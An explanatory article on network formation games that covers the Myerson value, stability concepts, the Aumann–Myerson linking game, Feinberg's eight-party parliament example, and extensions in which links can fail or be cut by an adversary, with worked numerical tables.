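# Network formation games: the Aumann–Myerson linking game and models that add attack, failure and protection

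## What a network formation game is

A network formation game is a model in which self-interested agents decide which links to build with one another, and each link can change every agent's payoff, not only the payoffs of the two agents it connects. The agents, or players, may be people, firms, countries or router operators. Economists and computer scientists use these games to predict which networks will form and to compare them with the networks that would be best for the whole group. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, distinguishes these problems from airline route planning, where a single actor chooses the entire network.

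### Players, links and components

A network can be drawn as numbered points for the players and lines for the links between them. If there are five players and lines join 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5, game theorists write the network as the list {12, 23, 45}. Players 1 and 3 have no direct link, but they are connected because a chain of links runs between them through player 2. A component is a set of players who can all reach one another along such chains and can reach nobody else. This network has two components, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. A player without links forms a component of one.

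A few network shapes recur. The empty network has no links, and the complete network has every possible link (with three players, a triangle). In a star, one central player is linked to each of the others, and there are no other links. A cycle is a chain of links that returns to its starting point. A tree is a connected network without cycles, so it connects n players with n − 1 links, the fewest possible.

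### From a network to payoffs

Every model needs a rule that gives each player a payoff based on the finished network. The simplest one in the security literature is the reachability benefit, under which a player receives 1 for every player in her component, including herself, and then pays for whatever she bought. In the drawing above, players 1, 2 and 3 each receive 3, while players 4 and 5 each receive 2. If links cost 1/2 each and player 2 paid for both of hers, she keeps 3 − 1 = 2. The distance between players doesn't affect the benefit. In *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization*, Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues (2016) defend ignoring distance for networks like the Internet, where data travels so fast that being central matters much less than being reachable.

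Models also differ on whose agreement a link requires. Goyal and colleagues use unilateral links, which one player pays for and the other has no say in. Benefits and risks still run in both directions, so a player can be infected through a link they never agreed to. A consent link, such as a trade agreement or a friendship, requires both players to agree, although either can end it alone. Gilles (2019), in *Building social networks under consent*, complains that one-sided link formation has "unnatural social foundations" and explains little of economic life. That seems right for alliances and friendships, but less so for hyperlinks, since anyone can link to anyone else.

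### The Myerson value

Some models first specify what each group of players can earn by cooperating, and then determine how much each player gets. A characteristic function v gives the amount v(S) that each group S can earn. In the three-player simple majority game, for example, three players share a prize of 1 by majority vote. Any majority can claim the prize, so v(S) = 1 when S has at least two members and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

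The Shapley value divides such a prize by marginal contributions. Let the players join one at a time, give each of them whatever her arrival adds to the group's earnings, and average over all possible orders. For player i among n players, the formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of players in S. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In the majority game the second arrival always completes a majority and collects the 1. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

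So far, anyone can cooperate with anyone. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the game in which only connected players can cooperate. In a given network, a group S earns the sum of v over the components that remain when only the links between members of S are kept. In the chain 1–2–3, players 1 and 3 without player 2 are two separate one-player components, so they earn 0 + 0 even though together they have enough votes to win. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, applies this to parliaments, where a left-wing and a right-wing party may refuse to govern as a pair but still join a government that includes a centre party.

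The table lists, for each order of arrival, the player whose arrival brings in the prize.

| Order of arrival | Single link 12 | Chain 1–2–3 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Myerson values of 1, 2, 3** | **1/2, 1/2, 0** | **1/6, 4/6, 1/6** | **1/3, 1/3, 1/3** |

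The rule dates from 1977, when Myerson proved in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* that there is only one fair way to assign payoffs to every possible network if each component must divide exactly what it earns. "Fair" here means that a new link changes the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount. The numbers in the table meet this condition. Adding link 23 to the single link 12 raises player 2 from 1/2 to 4/6 and player 3 from 0 to 1/6, a gain of 1/6 each. Adding link 13 to the chain then gives players 1 and 3 another 1/6 each. The player outside the new link can still lose, as player 1 loses 1/3 in the first step and player 2 loses 1/3 in the second.

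Jackson (2003), in *Allocation Rules for Network Games*, objects to the Myerson value giving 4/6 to the player in the middle of the chain. If any of the three could have stood in the middle just as well, and the players can still rearrange their links, equal shares look more natural. The Myerson value takes the existing network as fixed and does not account for the alternatives. When players choose their links with the Myerson value in view, the alternatives affect which links they choose, but not how the value is divided in a given network.

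When players bargain over how to divide the payoff while they form links, a player in a central position may get no more than the others. In *A One-Stage Model of Link Formation and Payoff Division*, Slikker and van den Nouweland (1997) let each player state the payoff she demands for each link she is willing to form. In one example, a pair earns 30 in total and all three players together earn 72. The Myerson value would give the middle player in a chain 34 and each end player 19, but the same chain can form in equilibrium with each player getting 24.

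### When a network is in equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, meaning that no player can gain by changing only her own. Suppose there are two players, the reachability benefit, and a unilateral link that costs 1/2. Without a link, each player's payoff is 1. If player 1 buys the link, her payoff is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 and player 2's is 2. This is a Nash equilibrium because player 1 would lose 1/2 by dropping the link and player 2 would lose 1/2 by buying a redundant second one.

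Nash equilibrium is a problematic concept when links require consent. Suppose all players announce at the same moment whom they want to link with, and a link forms only where two players name each other. The empty network is then a Nash equilibrium, because if nobody names anybody, no player can create a link alone. Gilles points out that this holds whatever the payoffs are. In the majority game, it holds even though any two players would gain 1/2 each from a link.

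Games that unfold in stages have a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point of the game on, including points that play never reaches. Suppose the two players above move in turn, so that player 1 buys the link or waits, and player 2 then decides whether to buy it herself. Player 2 could announce that she will never buy. If player 1 believes this, she buys, and neither can gain by changing, so these strategies are a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because once player 1 has waited, player 2 gains 1/2 by buying. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 waits and player 2 pays. The linking game of Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, in which pairs of players receive offers of links in turn, relies on this concept.

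Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, dealt with the problem of consent differently, by directly defining when a network is stable. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by cutting one of her links, and no unlinked pair would both accept a new link with at least one of the two strictly better off. In the majority game with Myerson values, only the triangle is pairwise stable. The empty network fails because any pair would gain by linking and getting 1/2 each. The single link 12 fails because players 2 and 3 both gain from adding link 23. That creates a chain, which fails because players 1 and 3 both gain from link 13. The resulting triangle is stable because a player who cuts a link falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Players 1 and 2 had 1/2 each when only they were linked and end with 1/3 each, because pairwise stability considers one change at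 a time and assumes that players don't look ahead.

Pairwise stability misses other profitable changes, which Jackson's survey describes. A player may gain by cutting several links at once even when cutting any single link would not help, and three or more players might profit from a joint rearrangement that no pair can make. A pairwise stable network always exists when the Myerson value sets the payoffs, but existence is not guaranteed under other payoff rules. In the survey's four-player trading example, the network cycles. From {12, 34}, where everyone has 7, players 2 and 3 link and rise to 8. Player 3 then drops player 4 and rises to 11, which leaves player 2 with 6. Player 2 drops player 3 and returns to 7. Players 3 and 4, who now have nothing, link for 7 each, which restores the original network.

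All these concepts rule out networks that somebody would want to change. As Gilles stresses, they do not explain how players would build one of the remaining networks from scratch.

### Measuring what self-interest costs

Social welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs. In the majority game it is 1 for every network except the empty one, so it is the same whether the players' shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 or all equal. Where links cost money, welfare varies between networks, and two ratios measure how much of it is lost to self-interest. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium.

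With three players, the reachability benefit, and unilateral links at 1.5 each, the best network is a chain. Each player reaches three people, counting herself, so welfare is 9 − 3 = 6. The chain is a Nash equilibrium if each end player buys her own link, since she pays 1.5 to reach two more people. It is not an equilibrium if the middle player buys both links, because she would drop a link that costs 1.5 and brings her one person. The empty network, with welfare 3, is also a Nash equilibrium, because each link a player could buy costs 1.5 and reaches only one more person. The price of stability is therefore 6/6 = 1 and the price of anarchy is 6/3 = 2. With a hundred players at the same link price, the empty network alone raises the price of anarchy above 98, which is why welfare results in this field often cover only equilibria with at least one link.

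### What a security model has to add

In the games above, nothing can fail. A model with failure has to specify what can fail, who or what picks the target, how far the damage spreads, and what protection players can buy. The five-player network {12, 23, 45} is large enough to show what difference each choice makes.

Either links or players can fail. If link 12 fails, player 1 survives but reaches only herself. A spare link between players 1 and 3 would have kept the original component connected after the loss of any one link. If player 2 fails, she receives nothing, and the spare link keeps only players 1 and 3 connected.

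The target may be random, or an adversary may choose it. In the model of Goyal and colleagues, the adversary inspects the finished network before attacking. Formally, the adversary is a rule that assigns a probability to each target, given that network. One version attacks where it will destroy the most players, and another picks an unprotected player at random.

In some models an attack destroys only its target, and in others the damage spreads. In the model of Goyal and colleagues, an attack on an unprotected player also destroys every unprotected player it can reach through other unprotected players. A maximal connected set of unprotected players is called a vulnerable region, and an attack on any member destroys the whole region. If no one in the drawing is protected, the vulnerable regions are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez,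 Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) describes a variant in which damage spreads across each link only with some probability.

The last modelling choice is whether players can buy protection. In some models they cannot, and can respond only through the links they build or avoid. In others a player can buy immunization, which in the basic models is perfect and also stops an attack from passing through her. Suppose player 2 buys it. The regions are now {1}, {3} and {4, 5}, so an adversary who wants the most victims attacks the second component instead of the first. Player 2's purchase saves players 1 and 3 at no cost to them, but it causes players 4 and 5 to die. Player 2 would otherwise have been certain to die and now gets a benefit of 3, so she would pay up to 3 for immunization. Against an adversary who strikes an unprotected player at random, her expected benefit rises only from 1.2 to 2.5,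 so immunization is worth 1.3 to her.

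## The Aumann–Myerson linking game

Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson set out the first network formation game in 1988, in a book of essays honouring Lloyd Shapley. The game has no attacks or failures. Pairs of players decide in turn whether to link, and once no pair wants another link, the Myerson value determines what each player earns. Much of the earlier theory of cooperation assumed that all players would work together if that earned the most, but in the linking game they may choose not to.

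### The rules

The game starts from a given network, which may be empty. All players know a fixed list of every possible pair. Each pair in turn gets an offer to link, and the link forms only if both players accept. Neither can break it afterwards. Everyone sees every answer. After the last pair, the offers start again from the top of the list, so a pair that has refused gets another chance. The game ends when a complete run through the list adds no link. Nieva (2005), in *An ANC Payoff Function for Networks with Sequentially Nash Coherent Plans*, compares this ending to bridge, because every remaining pair must have one last chance after the latest link.

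Players receive their Myerson values in the final network. They earn nothing from the networks formed along the way, so a player gains nothing from a strong position that later links eliminate.

Links are permanent and n players can form at most n(n − 1)/2 of them, so play must end. The game can therefore be solved by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then each earlier one in turn. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Nieva notes that the game always has at least one such equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

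### Why two players shut out a third

*Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson 2003, a reprint of the 1988 chapter) opens with a three-player example. A single player earns 0, any pair earns 60, and all three together earn 72. The Myerson values are as follows.

| Final network | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
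| Single link 12 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Chain 1–2–3 | 14 | 44 | 14 | 72 |
| Triangle | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Each player's figure for the chain is the average of what she adds over the six orders of arrival. Player 1 adds 60 when she arrives right after player 2 and before player 3. She adds 12 in each of the two orders in which she comes last, because players 2 and 3 have already earned 60 without her. In the other three orders she adds nothing, because she either arrives first or joins only player 3, to whom she has no link. Her average is (60 + 12 + 12)/6 = 14. Player 3's is the same, and player 2 gets the remaining 44.

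Backward induction starts from the chain, where players 1 and 3 get 14 each. They would get 24 each in the triangle, and no further link could take this gain away, so they link when their turn comes. The chain is therefore never the final network.

Now suppose only players 1 and 2 are linked, and players 2 and 3 get the chance to link. Player 2 refuses because she knows that players 1 and 3 would link next, leaving her with 24 instead of her current 30. She would accept if the chain could last, since it would give her 44. Player 1 refuses player 3 for the same reason. Player 3 would accept either link, since 24 is better than 0, but she can't form one alone.

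In the empty network everyone earns 0, so some pair will link before the game ends. That pair then refuses to link with the third player. The pair earns 60 in total, 12 less than all three players would earn if they were connected.

All three could do better with a contract. If player 3 joined for a payment of 4, players 1 and 2 could split the remaining 68 and get 34 each. Aumann and Myerson consider this offer and think that players 1 and 2 would not risk it, because once player 3 takes part in the negotiations, she is in the same position as the others and "anything can happen". The rules of the linking game reflect this pessimism, since a player can accept or refuse a link but can't make her acceptance depend on how the three will divide the money or on which links the others will refuse later.

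The outcome also depends on how much player 3 adds. If all three together earned w instead of 72, each would get w/3 in the triangle, so a linked pair would refuse to link with her if w were below 90, and the triangle would form if w were above 90. At w = 89, the pair would refuse in order to keep 30 each, even though including her would raise total earnings by 29.

Repeating the list is also essential. Suppose each pair got only one offer, in the order 12, 23, 13. If players 1 and 2 link and player 2 then refuses player 3, the last decision belongs to players 1 and 3. Player 1 can safely accept, because players 2 and 3 have used up their only offer. She would rise to 44, and player 2 would fall to 14. Player 2 anticipates this and links with player 3, after which players 1 and 3 complete the triangle. Players 1 and 2 can't do better by refusing each other at the start, because player 3 would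 then link with both of them and take 44, leaving them 14 each. So with a single round of offers, the players form the triangle and earn the full 72. Under the actual rules, player 2 can answer a link between players 1 and 3 by linking with player 3 as well. This credible threat deters player 1 from linking with player 3, and the group earns 12 units less as a result.

### Does every group link up completely?

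In the final network of this example, player 3 is left out and the other two players are directly linked. Aumann and Myerson regarded a coalition as having formed only if all members of a component are directly linked to each other. They asked whether this is true of every component in a final network, or whether some members might cooperate only through others.

In cooperative games generally, the linking game can end in an incomplete network. Later work looked for classes of games in which this can't happen. One candidate was convex games, in which a player's contribution grows with the size of the group she joins. The 60/72 game is not convex, because the second player to arrive adds 60 and the third only 12. *Incomplete Stable Structures in Symmetric Convex Games*, by Slikker and Norde, studied convex games in which a group's value depends only on its size. With up to five players, the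 complete network can always result from a subgame perfect equilibrium, and in strictly convex games every such equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as the complete network. But in one strictly convex game with six players, an equilibrium leads to an incomplete network in which two players are worse off than they would be in the complete one. *Symmetric Convex Games and Stable Structures* (2004) later showed that, in a specific six-player game of this kind, another equilibrium can still give everyone the payoffs of the complete network.

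In voting games, as in the majority game, any connected majority wins the whole prize, and further links only change how the prize is divided. Aumann and Myerson proved for a small class of voting games that every member of the winning group links to every other, and they left the question open for the rest.

### A parliament that stays incomplete

Ten years later, Feinberg found a voting game in which a connected but incomplete network is stable. Stable here means that players who start from the network add no link in any subgame perfect equilibrium, whatever the order of offers. The game is a parliament with 19 seats and eight parties, which hold 5, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 1 seats. A government needs at least 12 seats, and its members must be connected to one another, directly or through other members.

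In Feinberg's network, parties 1 to 6 are all linked to each other. Party 7 is linked to parties 1, 2 and 8, and party 8 is also linked to parties 2 and 3. Eight of the 28 possible links are missing.

These gaps stop only two otherwise viable groups from governing. In the group of parties 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8, party 8 has no link to the others. In the group of parties 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, party 7 has no link to the others. Each group has exactly 12 seats, so it needs every member.

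This shifts power by changing who collects the prize when the five members of one of these groups arrive first, which happens in 1/56 of all orders of arrival. With all links present, the fifth member to arrive completes the majority and collects the prize. With the group disconnected, the sixth party to arrive collects it, because any of the three outside parties would connect the group. So 1/56 of the prize, or 7.5/420, passes from the five members to the three outsiders. Each member loses 1.5/420 and each outsider gains 2.5/420.

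The next table gives all payoffs in units of 1/420. Players receive their Shapley values in the complete network and in any other network in which both groups are connected.

| Party | Seats | Feinberg's network | After connecting 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 | After connecting 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Both connected (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 123 | 124.5 | 120.5 | 122 |
| 2 | 1 | 27 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 22 |
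| 3 | 2 | 42 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 41 |
| 4, 5 and 6, each | 2 | 38 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 41 |
| 7 | 4 | 91 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 90 |
| 8 | 1 | 23 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 22 |

Suppose parties 4 and 8 get the chance to link. If they do, the group 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 can govern, and both parties gain at first: party 4 rises from 38 to 39.5 and party 8 from 23 to 24.5. But party 7 drops to 88.5, and it can get back to 90 by linking with any of parties 3 to 6, which would also gain. No other party can block that link, because a link needs only the consent of its two ends. Party 8 then ends up with 22, one less than it started with. It therefore refuses to link with party 4, and with parties 1, 5 and 6 for the same reason.

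Party 7 also refuses to link with party 4, for a similar reason. The link would raise party 7 from 91 to 92.5, but it would lower party 8 to 20.5 and party 1 to 120.5. Parties 1 and 8 would then link with each other, and party 7 would end at 90.

Every missing link has party 7 or party 8 at one end, so no missing link can form. Parties 4, 5 and 6 would each gain 3 units if the arrangement did not hold, but they are already linked to each other, and the only links still open to them are with parties 7 and 8.

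The order of offers does not affect this. If a run through the list has added no link before the last offer, refusing that offer ends the game in the present network. Party 7 or 8 prefers this to what would follow if the link formed, so the last offer fails. The parties to the previous offer know this and are in the same situation, so that offer fails too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer in any list.

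The example shows that two parties can refuse to govern without a third even when they care only about power. In real parliaments, the usual explanation for such a refusal is ideology. But parties 7 and 8 turn down links to protect only 1/420 of the prize each, less than a quarter of one percent, and a modest side payment from parties 4, 5 and 6 would change their minds. The example therefore settles the theoretical question but is weak evidence that calculations of this kind keep actual parties apart.

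Feinberg points out a more basic gap. The parties stay in this network if they start there, but nobody has shown that they would reach it from an empty one. He left open whether any incomplete network for a voting game can be both stable and the result of a subgame perfect equilibrium that starts without links. His second example, another eight-player game, makes the gap look serious. It has a stable network with two components, and adding three particular links produces a larger network that is also stable. Players who start from the smaller network never move to the larger one, so stability alone can't predict where players who start with no links will end up.

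### What the order of offers decides

The rules require pairs of players to consider links in some order, but real negotiations rarely have a preset order. If the order strongly affects the outcome, the linking game's prediction depends partly on the order the modeller chose.

In the simplest games, the order of offers has more effect on which players link than on what kind of network forms. Nieva solved the three-player majority game with offers in the order 12, 23, 13 and found that each of the three possible single links can be the final network. The same reasoning applies to the 60/72 game. If the first two pairs refuse, players 1 and 3 link, since otherwise everyone gets 0. Player 3 can foresee this when she is offered a link with player 2, and she is indifferent because she will get 30 with either partner. If players accept whenever they are indifferent, player 1 would get 0 by refusing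 player 2, so the first pair links, whereas if they refuse whenever they are indifferent, the last pair links. The theory predicts that two players will share 60 and leave out the third, but who gets 0 depends on how the players break ties.

*Order of Play in Sequential Network Formation* (San Román, 2025) studies the effect of order in a different sequential model, where links are costly. Players move one at a time. On her turn, a player may drop any of her links and propose one new link, which the chosen partner can accept or decline. Players want to be central in the network because links make their own efforts more productive. San Román says that when each link costs a fixed amount, the final network has the same structure whatever the order of play. When the cost rises with the number of links a player already has, the final structure depends on the order. For example, only certain orders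 produce cycles, or networks of two groups in which each player links to everyone in the other group and no one in their own. Moving last is usually a disadvantage, because by then the others tend to have as many links as they want.

This doesn't carry over directly to the linking game, because San Román's players choose whatever gives them the largest immediate gain, whereas the 60/72 result comes entirely from players who turn down an immediate gain. In the linking game, the last pair on the list may well end up with all the money. San Román does establish that order can matter even for the shape of a network, and that the cost of links can determine whether it does. This makes Feinberg's result more valuable, since it holds for every order.

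Slikker and van den Nouweland (1999), in *Network Formation Models With Costs for Establishing Links*, added link costs to the linking game. They found that the networks that form as costs rise depend on whether the underlying game is convex and whether it is superadditive, which means that two separate groups never earn less by joining forces.

The 60/72 game is superadditive but not convex, and in it higher costs can produce more links. Suppose both players pay c for each link they form. In the chain, players 1 and 3 gain 10 from linking before costs, so they link only if c is below 10. In that range player 2 still refuses to link with player 3, and a single link forms. If c is between 10 and 14, players 1 and 3 no longer want to link. This removes the threat that made player 2 refuse, so player 2 links with player 3, gaining 14 − c, and the chain becomes the final network. At c = 9 the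 players form one link and keep 42 in total after costs. At c = 12 they form two links and keep 24, although a single link would have left them 36. Above 14 the second link is too expensive, and a single link forms again until c reaches 30.

### What permanent links rule out

In the linking game, players cannot cut a link once it has formed, although real parties leave governments and real countries leave alliances. This assumption seems drastic because in both main examples, players refuse a link for fear of what it will lead to. They might have less to fear if they could cut the link when things went wrong.

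Cutting a link would not help them. In a superadditive game, removing a link can only lower the earnings of groups that contain both of its ends. A player who cuts one of her links lowers her own contributions and leaves the earnings of groups without her unchanged, so she can't gain from the cut itself. In the triangle of the 60/72 game, a player who cuts a link falls from 24 to 14. In Feinberg's parliament, suppose party 8 links with party 4 and party 7 responds by linking with party 5, which reduces party 8's payoff to 22. If party 8 then cut its link with party 4, its payoff would fall further, to 20.5. The harm comes from the link between parties 5 and 7, which party 8 can't cut.

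Permanence matters more when players could cut links together. If players 1 and 2 in the triangle both dropped player 3 at once, each would go from 24 to 30. But player 3 could propose the same plan to either of them, and nothing in the game determines which pair would succeed, so players who could make joint cuts might never settle down. Under some payoff rules, even single cuts can keep a network changing forever, as in the four-player trading example from Jackson's survey. Making links permanent ensures that play ends and gives a definite prediction, but it leaves out betrayal, which is a large part of what makes real coalitions unstable.

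### The fixed division of payoffs

The most criticized assumption is that the Myerson value divides the earnings regardless of what the players prefer. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, calls the assumption of a fixed rule "very restrictive", although his own model also relies on one. He defends it for models in which players form groups first and decide on the division later, because they need a forecast of how that bargaining will turn out and a formula can supply it.

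Whether the Myerson value is a good forecast depends on how people bargain. Navarro and Perea give it some support in *Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value*. In their procedure, linked pairs negotiate one after another over the difference between their final payoffs, and the players end up with their Myerson values. The proof requires the network to be a tree and the game to be strictly convex, so it doesn't cover the rule's best-known application, the 60/72 game. That game isn't convex, and the triangle, whose equal shares make players 1 and 2 turn player 3 away, isn't a tree.

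Other ways of dividing the money lead to other networks. In the one-stage game of Slikker and van den Nouweland, where players name a price for each link they are willing to form, the triangle can't be an equilibrium if anyone in it receives a positive amount. Whenever player 1 charges for her link with player 2, player 2 can drop that link, stay connected through player 3, and add the amount to her own price. The chain can be an equilibrium, but one of their theorems implies that in the 60/72 game the middle player must then get at least 48. If she got only 24, as in an equal split, she could drop one partner, keep the other at 24, and claim the remaining 36 of the 60 they can earn as a pair. With 48 for herself and 12 for each of the others, the same move would leave her with 60 − 12 = 48, so she gains nothing by it. The players then earn all 72 units, which never happens in the linking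 game with the same numbers.

Nieva keeps the linking game but changes how payoffs are divided. Like Jackson, he objects that the Myerson value ignores the other networks players could form. In his three-player variant, a pair offered a link also bargains over the sum of its two Myerson values in the network that the link would create. Each proposes a payoff for both players, and the link forms if their proposals match and add up to that sum. If the game then ends, they receive what they agreed, and the third player gets her own Myerson value. The complete network is the only one where there is nothing to bargain over, and everyone there gets the Shapley value.

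Nieva shows that the complete network never forms in this variant if the game is strictly superadditive, meaning that separate groups always earn more by combining. The 60/72 game is strictly superadditive and shows why. If players 1 and 2 are already linked and players 2 and 3 then link, players 2 and 3 have Myerson values of 44 and 14 in the resulting chain, so they have 58 to divide. In the original game, this second link was risky for player 2 because player 3 would then link with player 1 to raise her own payoff from 14 to 24. In this variant, player 2 can give player 3 slightly more than 24 of the 58, so player 3 no longer wants to link with player 1. Player 2 keeps almost 34, which is better than 30.

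A linked pair can't prevent this by dividing its 60 differently. However they split it, at least one of them has 30 or less and would gain by making such a deal with player 3. The single link therefore can't last. The chain becomes the final network, and the players earn the 12 units they lose in the original game. The loss in Aumann and Myerson's example comes from the ban on side payments as much as from the players' foresight. The efficient outcome is still unequal, because player 1 ends up with 14, whatever she and player 2 had agreed on before.

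In the majority game, the same calculation produces a tie. Players 2 and 3 would have 5/6 to divide, player 3 needs 1/3 to stay away from the triangle, and player 2 is left with 1/2, which she already has. Nieva breaks the tie by assuming that an indifferent player follows the request of the oldest pair she belongs to that has successfully cooperated. The first pair on the list then links, shares the prize equally and rejects both remaining links. This gives a unique prediction, where the original game allows any of three pairs. But the uniqueness comes from the assumption, which Nieva justifies only by remarking that people are often loyal to their oldest friends.

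The variant also only partly answers the objection that motivated it. The Myerson value still determines how much a pair can divide and what the third player receives, so the players' alternatives affect only the split within a pair. And because the model has only three players, it can't be applied to a parliament like Feinberg's, where parties 4, 5 and 6 would have the most to gain from paying someone to accept a link.

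## The linking game when links can fail

In Aumann and Myerson's game, links never break. If links could break after the network formed, two players who linked and shut out the third would depend on a single link, and the player they left out might be useful as a backup. To decide whom to link with, the players need to know what an unreliable network is worth to each of them.

### The expected Myerson value

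The standard definition comes from *Probabilistic graphs in cooperative games*, a 1995 working paper by Calvo, Lasaga and van den Nouweland that led to a 1999 article, *Values of games with probabilistic graphs*. Each pair of players i and j can communicate directly with probability p_ij, independently of the other pairs. In a network whose links can fail, p_ij is the probability that link ij survives, or 0 if the players never built it.

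A pair earns v({i, j}) if its link survives, and otherwise each player earns what she can alone. The pair's expected earnings are therefore

v_p({i, j}) = p_ij v({i, j}) + (1 − p_ij) [v({i}) + v({j})].

For a larger group S, the calculation covers every set L of links that might survive among its members:

v_p(S) = Σ [probability that exactly the links in L survive] × v_L(S),

where v_L(S) is the sum of v over the components that those links form within S. The expected Myerson value is the Shapley value of v_p. If every probability is 0 or 1, it is the ordinary Myerson value.

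Because the Shapley value is linear, averaging the earnings and then dividing them gives the same result as dividing them in each surviving network and then averaging. The second way is usually easier. For example, if each link in a chain in the 60/72 game survives with probability p, both links survive with probability p² and exactly one survives with probability 2p(1 − p). The middle player gets 44 in the first case and 30 in the second, so her expected Myerson value is 44p² + 60p(1 − p) = 60p − 16p².

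Calvo and colleagues proved that only one rule satisfies two conditions, both adapted from Myerson's:

- **Component efficiency.** The members of a component together receive exactly its expected earnings. A component here is a set of players joined by links that have some chance of surviving.
- **Fairness.** Removing any chance of a link between two players changes both of their payoffs by the same amount.

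The expected Myerson value is fair because the link between i and j matters only to groups that contain both, and i and j contribute equally to whatever it adds. No other rule meets both conditions. If two rules did but disagreed somewhere, there would be a case of disagreement with the smallest number of possible links. Removing any link from that case would make the rules agree. By fairness, the gap between the two rules must then be the same for the players at both ends of every link, and so for everyone in a component. But both rules give the component the same total, so the gap is zero.

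Calvo and colleagues also showed that in a superadditive game, when a link becomes more reliable, neither of the players it joins can lose, but other players can. In their example, a house sale creates a surplus of 1, the buyer and seller can always reach each other through a broker, and they find each other directly with probability p. The buyer and seller get (2 + p)/6 each, and the broker gets (1 − p)/3, which falls from 1/3 to nothing as p rises from 0 to 1.

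Their main application was to the Spanish parliament elected in June 1993, using political analysts' estimates of how compatible each pair of parties was as the link probabilities. The Basque party PNV had 5 of the 350 seats and a Shapley value of 0, because its votes could never complete a majority. With the estimates included, its value rose to 0.0502, all of it from connecting parties that might otherwise fail to cooperate. A better link between two parties could help some outsiders and hurt others. Raising the compatibility of two opposition parties, PP and IU, from 0.1375 to 0.7 lowered the value of the governing PSOE from 0.4523 to 0.4058, but raised that of CIU, which supported the government, from 0.1859 to 0.2074.

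### Independent failures in the 60/72 game

The expected Myerson value can replace the ordinary one in the linking game. The players build a network under the original rules, and when the offers end, each link survives independently with probability p. Nobody can repair a link or form a new one afterwards, and players care only about their expected payoff. The results below, and those for an adversary, are original calculations, not published findings.

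A lone pair earns 60 if its link survives, so each player expects 30p. In a chain, the middle player expects 60p − 16p² and each end player 30p − 16p².

In the triangle, all three links survive with probability p³, which gives each player 24. Each of the three possible chains survives with probability p²(1 − p). A player is in the middle of one of them and at the end of the other two, for 44 + 14 + 14 = 72. Each single link survives alone with probability p(1 − p)², and two of the three include her, for 30 + 30 = 60. She therefore expects

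24p³ + 72p²(1 − p) + 60p(1 − p)² = 12p³ − 48p² + 60p.

As in the original game, the chain is never final. Its end players gain 12p³ − 32p² + 30p each by linking with each other, which is positive for every p above 0. A linked pair that considers admitting the third player must therefore compare 30p with the triangle. The pair refuses if

30p > 12p³ − 48p² + 60p, which simplifies to 2p² − 8p + 5 < 0.

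This holds when p is above 2 − √6/2, or about 0.775. Below that, all three links form.

| p | Lone pair, each | Chain, middle | Chain, each end | Triangle, each | Final network | Total expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 44 | 14 | 24 | Single link | 60 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 41.0 | 14.0 | 23.9 | Single link | 54 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 37.8 | 13.8 | 23.4 | Single link | 48 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 34.2 | 13.2 | 22.6 | Triangle | 67.8 |
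| 0.5 | 15 | 26 | 11 | 19.5 | Triangle | 58.5 |

Unreliable links hurt the lone pair much more than the triangle. At p = 0.7, a player in a lone pair gets nothing 30% of the time. In the triangle, she gets nothing only if both her links fail, which happens 9% of the time.

The last column of the table shows that less reliable links can increase the group's total earnings. The total falls steadily from 60 to about 46.5 as p drops from 1 to the threshold, then jumps to nearly 70 when the players begin to build the triangle. For any p between about 0.525 and 0.775, the three players together earn more than they would if links never failed. The player who would have been left out gets all of the gain. The other two get at most about 23.3 each in this range, compared with 30 when links are perfectly reliable.

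### An adversary who cuts one link

The model of Calvo and colleagues assumes that links fail independently, so it cannot represent an adversary who always cuts exactly one link. With such an adversary, if link 12 is cut, link 23 is safe. Gómez González, González Arangüena and colleagues (2008) removed this restriction in *A value for generalized probabilistic communication situations* by allowing any probability distribution over whole networks. A group's expected earnings are then the average of what it earns in each network, and the Shapley value again divides them. Ghintran, González-Arangüena and Manuel (2011) note in *A probabilistic position value* that component efficiency and fairness carry over in adapted forms.

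The assumption that links fail independently is also doubtful in many cases without an attacker. Chakrabarti, Gogoi and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Values for Variable Network Games*, give the example of airlines that sell seats on each other's flights. An airline considers its whole strategic position when deciding whether to end one of these agreements, so whether one link survives depends on the others.

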